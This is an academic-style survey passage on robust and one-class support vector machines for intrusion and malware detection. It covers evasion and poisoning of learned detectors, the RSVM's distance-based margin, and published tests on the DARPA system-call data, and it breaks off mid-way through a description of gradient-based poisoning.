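# Robust support vector machines and learned anomaly detectors against evasion and poisoning in computer security

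## How learned detectors decide, and where an attacker can interfere

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or network and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. Malware scanners and spam filters do similar work on files and messages. Since the 1980s, researchers have built learned detection systems, which fit a statistical model to past activity and compare new activity with it, so that nobody has to write every rule by hand. A widely used model, the support vector machine (SVM), separates two classes of data with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.

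Learned detectors also give an attacker new ways to interfere. In evasion, the attacker changes an attack until a trained detector accepts it. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the detector learns the wrong model. Attempts to make SVMs withstand bad data go back at least to the robust support vector machine (RSVM) of 2002–2003, a variant that tolerates mislabelled training examples.

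### Signatures and models of normal activity

The older way to detect attacks uses signatures. An analyst writes a description of unwanted behaviour in advance, and the system searches for matches. This is fast and works well on known attacks, but an attacker can get past string matching by slightly altering the attack code, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) points out.

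An anomaly detector models normal activity and raises an alarm when new activity departs from the model, so it can in principle catch a zero-day attack, one that no defender has seen before. It also raises false alarms, because much harmless activity is unusual too, such as a new backup program or an accountant working through the night. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson pointed out that an attacker might also teach the system that illegitimate activity is normal. Many installations combine anomaly detection with signatures, which efficiently filter out most known attacks and leave the rest to the learned model.

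A two-class learner trains on labelled examples of both attacks and harmless activity and looks for a boundary between them. Someone has to label the examples by inspecting them or by running them on a test machine and watching what happens. A one-class learner trains only on normal activity, draws a boundary around it, and treats anything outside as anomalous. Perdisci, Gu and Lee, in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers...*, recommend one-class learning where normal examples are plentiful and attacks are scarce or hard to collect, as on most networks. The "normal" data is usually unlabelled traffic from a live network, which can first be run through a signature system to remove known attacks. The method assumes that attacks make up only a small part of this traffic, but an attacker who can send traffic to the network during collection can break that assumption.

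### Turning activity into numbers

Each packet or program is first converted into a list of numbers, called its features, and both kinds of detector compare only these lists.

A detector can represent a running program by its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, read data or start another program. If the detector counts each kind of call, a process that makes three open calls, twelve read calls, four write calls, three close calls and no execute calls becomes the vector (3, 12, 4, 3, 0). This vector does not record the order of the calls. Other detectors keep some of the order by recording short sequences of calls, and Axelsson describes a 1999 evaluation that did this for nine privileged Unix programs.

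A detector for network traffic can represent a packet's payload, or data portion, by the frequencies of its n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive bytes. A window of length n slides along the payload one byte at a time, and an n-gram's frequency is the number of times it appears divided by the number of window positions, which is l − n + 1 for a payload of l bytes. In the four-byte payload ABAB, a two-byte window has three positions (AB, BA, AB), so AB has frequency 2/3 and BA has 1/3. Single bytes give 256 features and pairs give 65,536. Longer n-grams capture more of a payload's structure, but the number of features soon becomes too large for a reliable model.

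Flow statistics are computed without the content of the traffic. A flow is the series of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. A detector might record its duration, the number of packets and the bytes in each direction, such as (2.5 seconds, 14 packets, 900 bytes out, 8,300 bytes in). These features can still be measured when the traffic is encrypted, but they hold no information about what the bytes do.

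The space of these numbers is the feature space, but the attacker must produce something in the problem space of real packets, files and processes. The map from the problem space to the feature space loses information. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give an example from spam filtering. The sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" use the same nine words, so a filter that records only which words occur, and not how often or in what order, cannot tell them apart.

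The loss can also hamper an attacker. A list of numbers that the detector would accept may not correspond to any working attack, because changing one byte of a program can stop it from running, and changing the number of packets also changes the number of bytes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that, for this reason, methods from continuous domains such as images often give infeasible results in security.

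### The support vector machine

Take a training set of n items, each a feature vector xᵢ with a label yᵢ of +1 (attack) or −1 (harmless). A linear SVM computes

f(x) = sign(w·x + b),

where the vector w sets the direction of a flat boundary, the hyperplane, and the number b sets its position. If some hyperplane separates the two classes, infinitely many usually do. The SVM picks the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest training point, because a wide margin tends to mean fewer errors on new data. With w and b scaled so that the nearest points satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) = 1, that distance is 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin comes from the smallest w. The hard-margin SVM therefore solves

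minimise ½‖w‖², subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

This has no solution if even one mislabelled item sits deep among the other class. The soft-margin SVM allows violations and charges for them:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack variable ξᵢ measures how far item i violates the margin. It is zero for a point on or beyond the correct edge of the margin, between 0 and 1 for a point inside the margin but still on the right side of the boundary, and above 1 for a point on the wrong side. The constant C sets how heavily training penalizes slack. A large C makes the boundary fit individual points more closely, including mislabeled ones, while a small C allows more training errors in exchange for a wider margin.

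The dual, an equivalent form of the problem, gives each training item a weight αᵢ between 0 and C, and the solution is w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Most weights are zero, and only the items with non-zero weight, called support vectors, determine the boundary. (Biggio and colleagues use "support vectors" only for points exactly on the margin and call points that violate it error vectors, but the wider usage is more common.) To move the boundary, an attacker must therefore create support vectors or displace existing ones. A training point that violates the margin has the maximum weight, C.

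Many data sets have no good flat boundary. A kernel κ(x, z) is a function that gives the inner product of two items after some mapping φ into a richer space, without computing the mapping itself. The SVM then decides by the sign of

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢκ(xᵢ, x) + b,

and a flat boundary in the richer space can be a curved one in the original feature space. The polynomial kernel (x·z + 1)² takes pairs of features into account, which helps when neither feature is suspicious alone. The Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − z‖²) measures similarity: it equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ.

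### The one-class version

Schölkopf (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, adapted the SVM to data without labels. The aim is a function that is positive in the region where the training data lies and negative elsewhere. The one-class SVM finds it by separating the training data from the origin of the kernel's space:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νm)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

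Here m is the number of training items, ρ is the offset of the hyperplane from the origin, and ν, between 0 and 1, caps the share of training items that may fall outside. Perdisci and colleagues write C for this quantity, which invites confusion with the two-class C. A new item z passes as normal if

Σ αᵢκ(xᵢ, z) ≥ ρ,

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(νm). With a Gaussian kernel the left side is a weighted average of z's similarity to the support vectors, so the rule amounts to asking whether z is similar enough to typical training items. The Gaussian kernel also guarantees that the separation is possible: every similarity is positive, so all the mapped points lie on the same side of the origin.

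Setting ν provides a crude first defence against dirty training data, limited by the constraints on the weights. With 10,000 training items and ν = 0.01, each weight is at most 0.01, and every item outside the boundary has exactly that weight. Since the weights add up to 1, no more than 100 items can lie outside. A few stray attacks in the training traffic may well be among those 100. But if an attacker gets 101 identical copies of one attack into the 10,000 items, there are too many to all lie outside, and because they are identical, they must all lie inside. The detector will then accept that attack as normal.

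### Thresholds, error rates and rare attacks

A detector gives each item a continuous score and decides whether to raise an alarm by comparing the score with a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that do. Moving the threshold to catch more attacks also flags more harmless items. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It runs from (0, 0), where nothing raises an alarm, to (1, 1), where everything does. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these points, and a useful detector has a curve well above it.

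Heller, Svore and colleagues ran an early test of a one-class SVM in *One Class Support Vector Machines for Detecting Anomalous Windows Registry Accesses*. They trained it on about 500,000 attack-free accesses to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, and tested it on about 300,000 more, of which roughly 2,000 came from attacks. At one threshold the detector flagged 0.79% of normal records and 0.37% of attack records, which is worse than guessing. At another it flagged 8.75% of normal records and 22% of attack records, which amounts to some 26,000 false alarms and about 440 correct ones. A simpler method, which estimated the probability of each record, did better on the same data. These rates are per record, and most attacks touch the registry many times, so a detector that flags a fifth of the attack records may still catch a much larger share of the attacks.

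ROC curves leave out how rare attacks are. Consider a web service that receives one million requests a day, ten of them attacks, and a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5%, which sounds good. The 999,990 harmless requests produce about 5,000 false alarms. Even if the detector catches all ten attacks, only ten alarms in about 5,010 are real, roughly one in 500. In general,

share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F),

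where p is the share of items that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. When p is tiny, F decides almost everything. For half the alarms in this example to be real, F would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Axelsson illustrated this argument with a small installation that writes one million audit records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With a perfect detection rate and a false positive rate of one in 100,000 records, 66% of alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share to 58%, while keeping detection perfect but raising the false positive rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to 2%. In published evaluations, Axelsson found that two anomaly detectors from a 1993 study had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while two learned detectors came close to the target, though only on system-call traces.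 Axelsson had to guess how many false alarms an operator would tolerate, because nobody had tested this in computer security. Studies of plant operators suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

NIST still lists the need for very low rates of both false positives and missed attacks as a particular difficulty of anomaly detection, and adds that trying to achieve both makes models susceptible to attack. One reason, in the case of the one-class SVM, is that an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to accept a larger region of feature space as normal, which gives an attacker more ways to avoid detection.

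### What an attacker can change and know

All these methods assume that the data a detector processes in use comes from the same distribution as its training data. An attacker has a strong incentive to break that assumption. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the first version of the usual classification of such attacks. The full scheme, from 2010, classifies attacks by whether the attacker influences training, what kind of error the attacker wants, and how wide a range of items the error should affect.

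Barreno and colleagues call attacks that influence the training data causative and those that leave the trained model alone exploratory. These correspond broadly to poisoning and evasion. In an integrity attack, the attacker tries to get something harmful past the detector. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to cause false positives, so that the system blocks legitimate users or raises so many alarms that its operator switches it off.

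Poisoning can make a detector let malicious input through or block legitimate input. A spammer who wants a future message to pass can first send harmless messages containing the same words and wait for the filter to retrain on them. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack that blocked legitimate traffic by exploiting Autograph, a system that wrote its own signatures for worms. The attacker scanned the network from one machine so that Autograph marked it as infected, then sent packets from that machine that imitated legitimate traffic. Autograph then wrote signatures that blocked the legitimate traffic.

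Nearly all research on test-time attacks concerns hiding from the detector, typically through mimicry, which makes an attack look like the activity the detector has learned as normal. An attacker can also flood a trained detector. For example, if a system blocks any machine that sends attacks, an attacker can forge attacks that appear to come from an innocent machine. Barreno and colleagues found little work on this and suspected that attackers without access to training have easier ways to disrupt a service.

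Either kind of attack may be targeted, as when one particular message must get through, or indiscriminate, as when any of many variants will do. Later versions of the scheme, including those by Biggio and colleagues and by NIST, add privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model.

The damage an attack does depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the parameters of the trained model, and the deployed detector's outputs for inputs the attacker submits. In NIST's terms, an attacker with full knowledge of the system makes a white-box attack, one who can at most submit inputs and observe the results makes a black-box attack, and gray-box attacks cover everything in between. Partial knowledge is often more useful than it seems, because the attacker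 can train a surrogate model, a copy of the detector built from similar data or from the detector's outputs. The attacker then plans the attack against the copy and tries the result on the original.

Researchers deliberately assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, although this is usually unrealistic, because it gives a lower bound on the detector's performance. A defence that fails once somebody learns its settings also depends on a secret that may not last. Real attackers can be much less sophisticated. NIST describes a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. Full-knowledge tests therefore measure worst-case performance better than performance against everyday attacks.

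### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers on learned detectors use "robust" for two properties, often without distinguishing them. One is tolerance of bad training data, especially wrong labels. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a small share of deviant data can shift a result. Barreno and colleagues describe two of its measures. The influence function gives the effect of contamination on a procedure, and the breakdown point is the level of contamination at which an attacker can shift the result by any amount. One extreme value among a hundred can shift their mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the good values until about half the data is bad. The RSVM belongs to this tradition because it is meant to stop mislabelled examples from distorting the boundary.

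The other property is resistance to an opponent who studies the detector and chooses inputs to defeat it. For poisoning, the two meanings partly overlap. Robust statistics assumes that the contaminated share of the data is as harmful as it could be, so its guarantees also cover a deliberate poisoner who controls no more than that share. An experiment that flips labels at random supports a much weaker claim, because a poisoner will concentrate errors where they do the most harm and random flipping does not.

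Protecting the training data does little to prevent evasion, because the attacker leaves that data alone and looks for an attack that falls on the accepted side of the boundary. Even a one-class SVM trained on the byte frequencies of clean traffic will accept any attack whose bytes occur in the right proportions.

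## Support vector machines that tolerate mislabelled training data

Clean training data is hard to get. *Robust Support Vector Machines for Anomaly Detection in Computer Security* (Hu, Liao and Vemuri, 2003) gives the usual reasons. The line between normal and abnormal behaviour is often unclear, so people label some examples wrongly. A new detector also treats everything it records during an initial period as normal, including any attacks, and the operator has to repeat this training from time to time because normal activity changes.

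The data sets researchers use to compare detectors contain wrong labels too. CIC-IDS2017, a collection of network flows, is one of the most used. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites earlier work that found systematic labelling errors in it and showed that the errors substantially change reported detection performance. The cleaned version in that paper holds 1,432,904 harmless flows but only 104 web attacks. If one harmless flow in 10,000 were labelled "web attack", the false web attacks would outnumber the real ones. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) reports on two intrusion data sets in which more than half the malicious samples are identical to harmless ones. Either many of those labels are wrong or the features omit whatever distinguished the samples.

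A soft-margin SVM is sensitive to mislabelled training data. An attack mislabelled as normal that lies deep among other attacks has a large slack, and training can often lower the objective by bending the boundary around it. With a Gaussian kernel, this may create a small "normal" region in the middle of the attacks, and the detector then accepts any new attack that falls inside it.

### A margin that depends on distance from the class centre

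Song, Hu and Xie (2002), in *Robust support vector machine with bullet hole image classification*, proposed the RSVM for a problem outside computer security. It replaces the slack variable, whose value training chooses, with an allowance that is fixed before training starts. The allowance grows with an item's distance from the centre of its labelled class, on the assumption that a mislabelled item usually lies far from the other items with the same label. If g(x) = w·φ(x) + b is the score before taking its sign, the RSVM solves

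minimise ½‖w‖², subject to yᵢg(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − λD²(xᵢ) for every i.

D²(xᵢ) is the squared distance in the kernel's space between item i and the centre of its labelled class, divided by the largest such squared distance in that class. It therefore runs from 0 to 1. The centre is the mean of φ over the n items with that label, and the kernel gives the distance without computing φ:

‖φ(x) − centre‖² = κ(x, x) − (2/n) Σ κ(x, xⱼ) + (1/n²) ΣΣ κ(xⱼ, xₖ).

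With a Gaussian kernel, the first term is always 1 and the last is the same for every item in a class, so only the middle term varies within the class. An item is far from the centre if its average similarity to items with the same label is low. If the kernel is very narrow, nearly all items are dissimilar to each other, so they all get about the same allowance.

The parameter λ sets the size of the allowance, and λ = 0 gives the hard-margin SVM. A training item on the wrong side of the boundary has a negative yᵢg(xᵢ), which satisfies the constraint only if λD² is greater than 1. Since D² is at most 1, this requires λ to be greater than 1. At λ = 2, only items with D² above one half can lie on the wrong side.

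This matters when identical items in a data set have opposite labels. Adding the constraints for two such items gives λ(D₁² + D₂²) ≥ 2, which is impossible for any λ below 1. The RSVM then has no solution, whereas the soft-margin SVM always has one.

The dual problem is

maximise Σ αᵢ(1 − λD²(xᵢ)) − ½ ΣΣ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 and αᵢ ≥ 0.

The soft-margin dual differs in that its first sum is Σ αᵢ and no weight may exceed C. In the soft-margin SVM, every item that violates the margin is a support vector with weight C, whereas the RSVM gives an item a positive weight only if it has used up its allowance exactly. An item may lie inside the margin, or even on the wrong side of the boundary, and still have weight zero. The RSVM therefore tends to have fewer support vectors and a smoother boundary.

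Without the cap C, the RSVM must satisfy every training item's constraint, however narrow the margin becomes. This is a problem when a mislabelled item lies close to the centre of the wrong class, because it gets almost no allowance. The allowance also depends only on position, so a correctly labelled but unusual attack gets as much as a mislabelled item at the same distance.

### A worked example

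In an example with a single feature and a linear kernel, the items labelled normal are at 4, 5, 6 and −3, and those labelled as attacks are at −4, −5 and −6. The item at −3 is a mislabelled attack. Without it, the hard-margin boundary would be at 0.

The centre of the items labelled normal is at 3, and their distances from it are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Dividing the squared distances by 36 gives D² values of 0.03, 0.11, 0.25 and 1. The centre of the attacks is at −5, so D² is 0 for the middle attack and 1 for the other two.

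| Setting | Boundary | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hard margin (λ = 0) | −3.5 | −4 and −3 |
| λ = 1 | −3.0 | −5 and −3 |
| λ = 2 | about −0.37 | −5 and 4 |

With a hard margin, the boundary must lie between −4 and −3. At λ = 1, the mislabelled item may lie on the boundary but not beyond it, so it still determines the boundary's position. At λ = 2, it may lie on the wrong side and no longer affects the solution. The boundary then depends on the attack at −5, which must have a score of at least 1, and the normal item at 4, which must have at least 1 − 2/36, or 0.94. The boundary divides the nine units between them in the ratio 1 to 0.94, which puts it close to 0. A soft-margin SVM with a small enough C would also leave the item at −3 on the wrong side, but it would apply the same C to every item.

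The method depends on the class centre, which is a mean, so enough wrong labels will shift it. With three copies of the mislabelled item, half the items labelled normal are mislabelled and their centre falls to 1. The genuinely normal item at 6 is then farthest from the centre, and the boundary at λ = 2 moves back to about −2.2. With ten copies, the boundary reaches −3.9, which is worse than the hard-margin SVM's −3.5.

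With a Gaussian kernel, far fewer copies can be enough. If 10% of the items labelled normal are copies of one attack, each copy has an average similarity of at least 0.1 to its labelled class. If the genuine normal items vary so much that their average similarity is below 0.1, the copies count as closer to the centre than the genuine items.

### The 2003 test on system calls

Hu and colleagues tested the RSVM on data from a 1998 evaluation of intrusion detection systems. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored the evaluation. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the network of an Air Force base to produce seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data. One machine on this network, running the Solaris operating system, logged its programs' system calls with the Basic Security Module (BSM). The logs group processes into sessions, one for each network connection,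 at about 500 a day. Hu and colleagues represented each process by how many times it made each kind of system call.

Hu and colleagues took their 300 normal training processes from four days without attacks, which had 606 distinct processes. They chose 28 attack processes by hand from 55 attack sessions, because most processes in an attack session are harmless. In one session containing the Eject exploit, 13 of the 14 processes were ordinary programs such as the login program and a compiler. For a second, noisy training set, they relabelled 16 of the 28 attack processes as normal. This left 12 labelled attacks and 316 "normal" processes, about 5% of which were mislabelled. The test set had 5,285 normal processes from a fifth attack-free day and 22 attack sessions from the two test weeks. The system is a two-class learner, although Hu and colleagues describe it as an anomaly detector.

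They compared the RSVM with a standard soft-margin SVM and a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier raises an alarm if a new process exactly matches a training attack, and accepts the process if it exactly matches a normal training process. Otherwise it averages the process's five highest similarities to normal processes and raises an alarm if the average is too low.

In this test, the false positive rate is the share of normal processes that are flagged, and the detection rate is the share of attack sessions with at least one flagged process. The results for false positive rates below 3% come from a longer version of the paper, Hu, Liao and Vemuri's *Robust Anomaly Detection Using Support Vector Machines*.

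| Training labels | Measure | RSVM | Standard SVM | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Detection at zero false positives | 74.7% | about 50% | 13.6% |
| Clean | Detection below 1% false positives | 81.8% | 81.8% | 63.6% |
| Clean | False positives at full detection | 3% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| 16 wrong | Detection at zero false positives | 50% | 54% | not given |
| 16 wrong | Detection below 3% false positives | 81.8% | 54.2% | 57.6% |
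| 16 wrong | False positives at full detection | 8% | nearly 100% | never reached |

With false positives below 3%, the RSVM detected 18 of the 22 attack sessions and the standard SVM about 12. This is better evidence for the RSVM than the last row, where the gap is largest, because full detection depends entirely on the hardest session. One session had only one process to test, and that process exactly matched one of the 16 mislabelled ones. The nearest-neighbour classifier therefore accepted it and could never detect more than 21 sessions. The same session may have kept the standard SVM from full detection.

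Other rows favour the standard SVM or show no difference. With clean labels and a false positive rate below 1%, the range that Hu and colleagues considered usable, the two methods tied at 81.8%, or 18 of 22 sessions. With 16 wrong labels and no false positives, the standard SVM led by one session, at 54% against 50%. Some published rates, such as 74.7% and 57.6%, do not match a whole number of sessions out of 22, so they may come from between two points on a curve.

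Hu and colleagues drew the SVM curves by varying the regularisation parameters instead of a threshold, so each point on a curve is a separately trained model. The curve shows what an operator could achieve by picking the best setting with hindsight. They do not say which values of λ they used, so it is unclear whether the RSVM ever left a training process on the wrong side. At a false positive rate of 8%, the detector would flag about 420 harmless processes in one day on one machine, and even at 1% it would flag about 50.

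The RSVM was also faster. An SVM's running time grows in proportion to its number of support vectors, and the RSVM had fewer than the standard SVM. On clean data, it had 30 support vectors compared with 45, and took 71% as long to classify the normal test processes. On noisy data, it had 15 compared with 40, and took 42% as long. Nearest-neighbour classification can be much slower, because nearly all of its computation happens when a new process arrives.

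Zhang and Shen (2004), in *Online Training of SVMs for Real-time Intrusion Detection*, ran a similar test on the same logs. They trained on 400 normal and 30 attack processes, and for the noisy set they relabelled 15 of the attack processes as normal. With false positives below 1%, the noisy labels reduced the standard SVM's detection rate from 80% to 50%, but the RSVM's only from 83.3% to 73.3%. A plain one-class SVM, which does not use labels, detected 83.3% in both cases, matching the RSVM on the correct labels and beating it on the noisy ones. All these rates are multiples of one thirtieth, although the test set had 25 attack sessions, so it is not clear exactly what they measure.

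### Criticism of the DARPA data

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* had criticised the DARPA evaluation at length in 2000, before either of these tests. The evaluators published no evidence that their simulated background traffic would trigger false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks are full of malformed packets and spontaneous floods, which the simulation apparently left out. On four days that McHugh sampled, the simulated network carried between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. The mix of attacks was also unrealistic, because probes are by far the most common kind in practice, but the evaluation had 64 probes and 114 attacks in which a user gained administrator rights.

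McHugh looked mainly at the network data and did not study the BSM logs in detail. He doubted that these logs alone record enough to detect intrusions, but acknowledged that some systems had done well with them. He also argued that an evaluation should count errors in the same unit that the detector classifies. This objection applies to the RSVM test, where Hu and colleagues' detector classifies processes but their detection rate counts sessions. A session with many processes gives the detector many chances to raise an alarm.

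Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how much a simulation can distort results. Their deliberately crude detector checks one byte of each packet that opens a connection and raises an alarm if its value never occurred in training. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, about as well as the best systems in the 1999 evaluation. When they mixed in real traffic from a university server, it detected none. The simulated training traffic contained only 29 distinct client addresses, against 24,924 in the real traffic, so almost any new address looked suspicious. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, later found extreme variation over time in the same data.

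These faults concern the 1999 network packets, so they may not apply to the RSVM test, which used the 1998 system-call logs. They still make the absolute false positive rates hard to trust. Comparing methods on the same data is more reliable, but it can still mislead. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early speech recognition researcher, who found that changing the test data changed the outcome of such comparisons until the data set became much larger. The RSVM comparison used 22 attack sessions.

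The test with 16 relabelled processes also provides little evidence about a deliberate attacker. Hu and colleagues relabelled one fixed selection of distinct processes from those they already had. An attacker could insert many copies of the one attack that matters, or write a process that resembles normal ones and so gets almost no allowance. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) was among the first papers to study SVMs trained on data in which an adversary chooses which labels are wrong.

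### Robust and eta one-class SVMs

A one-class SVM has no labels to get wrong, but attacks in its training data act as mislabelled normal items. Amer, Goldstein and Abdennadher, in *Enhancing One-class Support Vector Machines for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, a paper from 2013, adapted two methods for noisy labels to this case. Their robust one-class SVM carries over the idea of the RSVM:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − λD(xᵢ),

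where D is the normalised squared distance to the centre of all the training data. In the dual, which minimises ½ΣΣ αᵢαⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + λΣ αᵢD(xᵢ) with weights that add up to 1, putting weight on a distant item costs extra. The boundary therefore depends more on central items. The price is that the parameter ν disappears, and with it the limit on how many training items may fall outside. In principle, the model could mark every training item as an outlier. Amer and colleagues therefore rank items by a continuous score instead of relying on the boundary alone.

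The eta one-class SVM removes suspicious items altogether. Each training item gets a number ηᵢ, which is 1 if the item counts as normal and 0 if training should ignore it:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + Σ ηᵢ max(0, ρ − w·φ(xᵢ)), subject to Σ ηᵢ ≥ βn.

At least a share β of the n items must count as normal. Finding the best boundary and the best η together is a non-convex problem, so the algorithm alternates between them. It starts with every ηᵢ at 1 and fits a boundary. It then ranks the items by how far they fall outside, keeps the share β that fits best, sets ηᵢ to 0 for the rest, and refits the boundary. It repeats these steps until it converges, though not necessarily to the best solution.

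Amer and colleagues tested both on four general data sets, none of them about intrusions, with 1.9% to 3.4% outliers. They trained and tested on the same unlabelled data. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal item.

| Data set | Plain one-class SVM | Robust | Eta | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
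| Ionosphere | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Shuttle | 0.994 | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.921 |
| Breast cancer | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Satellite | 0.860 | 0.886 | 0.854 | 0.900 |

The robust SVM was more accurate than the plain SVM on two data sets and less accurate on the other two, and Amer and colleagues saw no significant improvement overall. They considered the eta version the most promising, but its gains over the plain SVM were small and it did slightly worse on two sets. Its improvement in speed was clearer. On the shuttle data, which has 46,464 items, the plain SVM had 21,374 support vectors and took 747 seconds, while the eta version had 8 and took 4 seconds.

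Dropping suspicious items and retraining is still a standard method. *RoCA* (2025), on anomaly detection in time series, lists it among three current ways to train on contaminated data, but objects that it discards information about anomalies that the model could use. A newer alternative trains the model on these items as examples of anomalies. The eta method has a further weakness because it fits its first boundary to all the data, so a cluster of attacks can lie inside that boundary. Those attacks then rank among the best-fitting items and stay in the training set.

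This can easily happen with a one-class SVM, even when ν is high enough for it to exclude the whole cluster. *Data Depth as a Risk*, a 2025 paper, describes a test with 200 points, 20 of them from a separate cluster of outliers. With ν = 0.15, up to 30 points could fall outside the boundary, but the SVM still accepted new points from the outlier cluster. Points in a compact cluster are similar to one another, so the SVM can easily include them and leave out scattered normal points instead.

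A much larger test gave a more favourable result. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained eleven detectors on normal sensor readings from a water-treatment testbed, to which they added attack readings equal to 1% to 10% of the normal data. They measured F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. The one-class SVM scored 0.814 on clean data and lost at most 0.068 when attack readings were added. A nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.848 to about 0.335 with only 1% contamination. This detector scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training item, so five similar attack readings in the training data are enough to make an attack look normal.

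Ozbek and colleagues reset every detector's threshold using labelled data that they had kept clean, so their test did not use the SVM's own boundary. With ν = 0.01 and 10% contamination, that boundary would have had to include most of the added attacks. The test shows that the SVM still ranked attacks as more anomalous than most normal readings, which helps an operator only if they have clean, labelled data to set the threshold. They also note that they did not optimise their contamination against any detector.

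### Recent work on wrong labels

Newer two-class SVMs limit the effect of a wrong label by changing the penalty for a violation. In the soft-margin SVM, this penalty grows without limit as an item moves farther onto the wrong side. A truncated or bounded loss stops growing at some point, beyond which the item no longer influences the boundary. The RSVM sets the tolerance for an item before training, based on its distance to the class centre, whereas a bounded loss sets it during training, based on the distance to the boundary. Bounded losses generally make the problem non-convex, so training may not find the best solution.

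*Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) reports a test on two general data sets, with up to 10% of the labels in each class flipped at random. Every method lost accuracy, but the truncated-loss SVM was the most accurate at each noise level. Two other SVM variants used nearly all the training items as support vectors. For a related bounded loss, *Sparse ε insensitive zone bounded asymmetric elastic net support vector machines* (2026) proves that the influence function is bounded, so one bad item can have only a limited effect. The influence function describes the effect of contamination as the contaminated share approaches zero, so this proof does not show how the SVM behaves when 5% of the labels are wrong, as in the 2003 test.

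Another approach is to find and correct the wrong labels, so that any kind of detector can then train on the data. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026), a paper on Android malware, explains that general methods for this work less well on malware because its feature space is large and complex. It describes several methods designed for malware, including Differential Training, which processes the data set in different ways, compares each sample's losses, and treats samples with unusual losses as probably mislabelled.

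*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) compares ten kinds of model trained to sort 8,054 Windows malware samples into seven families, with between 10% and 100% of the training labels flipped at random. The SVM started at about 96% accuracy and lost almost none of it until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, started higher but lost accuracy steadily from the beginning.

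The number of families helps explain why the SVM tolerated so many wrong labels. If 60% of a family's labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the six other families, each wrong label accounts for only 10% of that family's samples, while the right one accounts for 40%. A detector that separates attacks from harmless activity has only two classes, so flipping half of the training labels at random leaves no information about which samples are attacks.

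## Training data chosen by an attacker

A poisoner usually cannot change the stored training data but can often add to it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gives the example of honeypots, which are decoy machines that collect malware for training. An attacker can send chosen samples to these machines.

For an SVM trained once on a fixed data set, the attacker faces a problem with two levels. Let T be the clean training data, P the poison and V a separate validation set on which the attacker measures the damage:

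choose P to maximise Σ max(0, 1 − yₖg(xₖ)) over the items k in V, where g is the score of the SVM fitted to T and P together.

The sum is the hinge loss, the soft-margin penalty, on items outside the training data. The attacker chooses P at the outer level, and the defender trains as usual at the inner level. The poison affects the loss only through the fitted SVM, so the attacker would have to train a new SVM to evaluate each candidate P. Finding the best P is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, so in practice attackers accept a good local solution.

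### Following the gradient through the SVM

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's attack adds one item with a fixed label and moves it step by step in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest. To find this direction, the attacker needs to know how the whole SVM responds to a small movement of the item, which the conditions for an optimal SVM make it possible to calculate. Each support vector s that lies exactly on the margin satisfies

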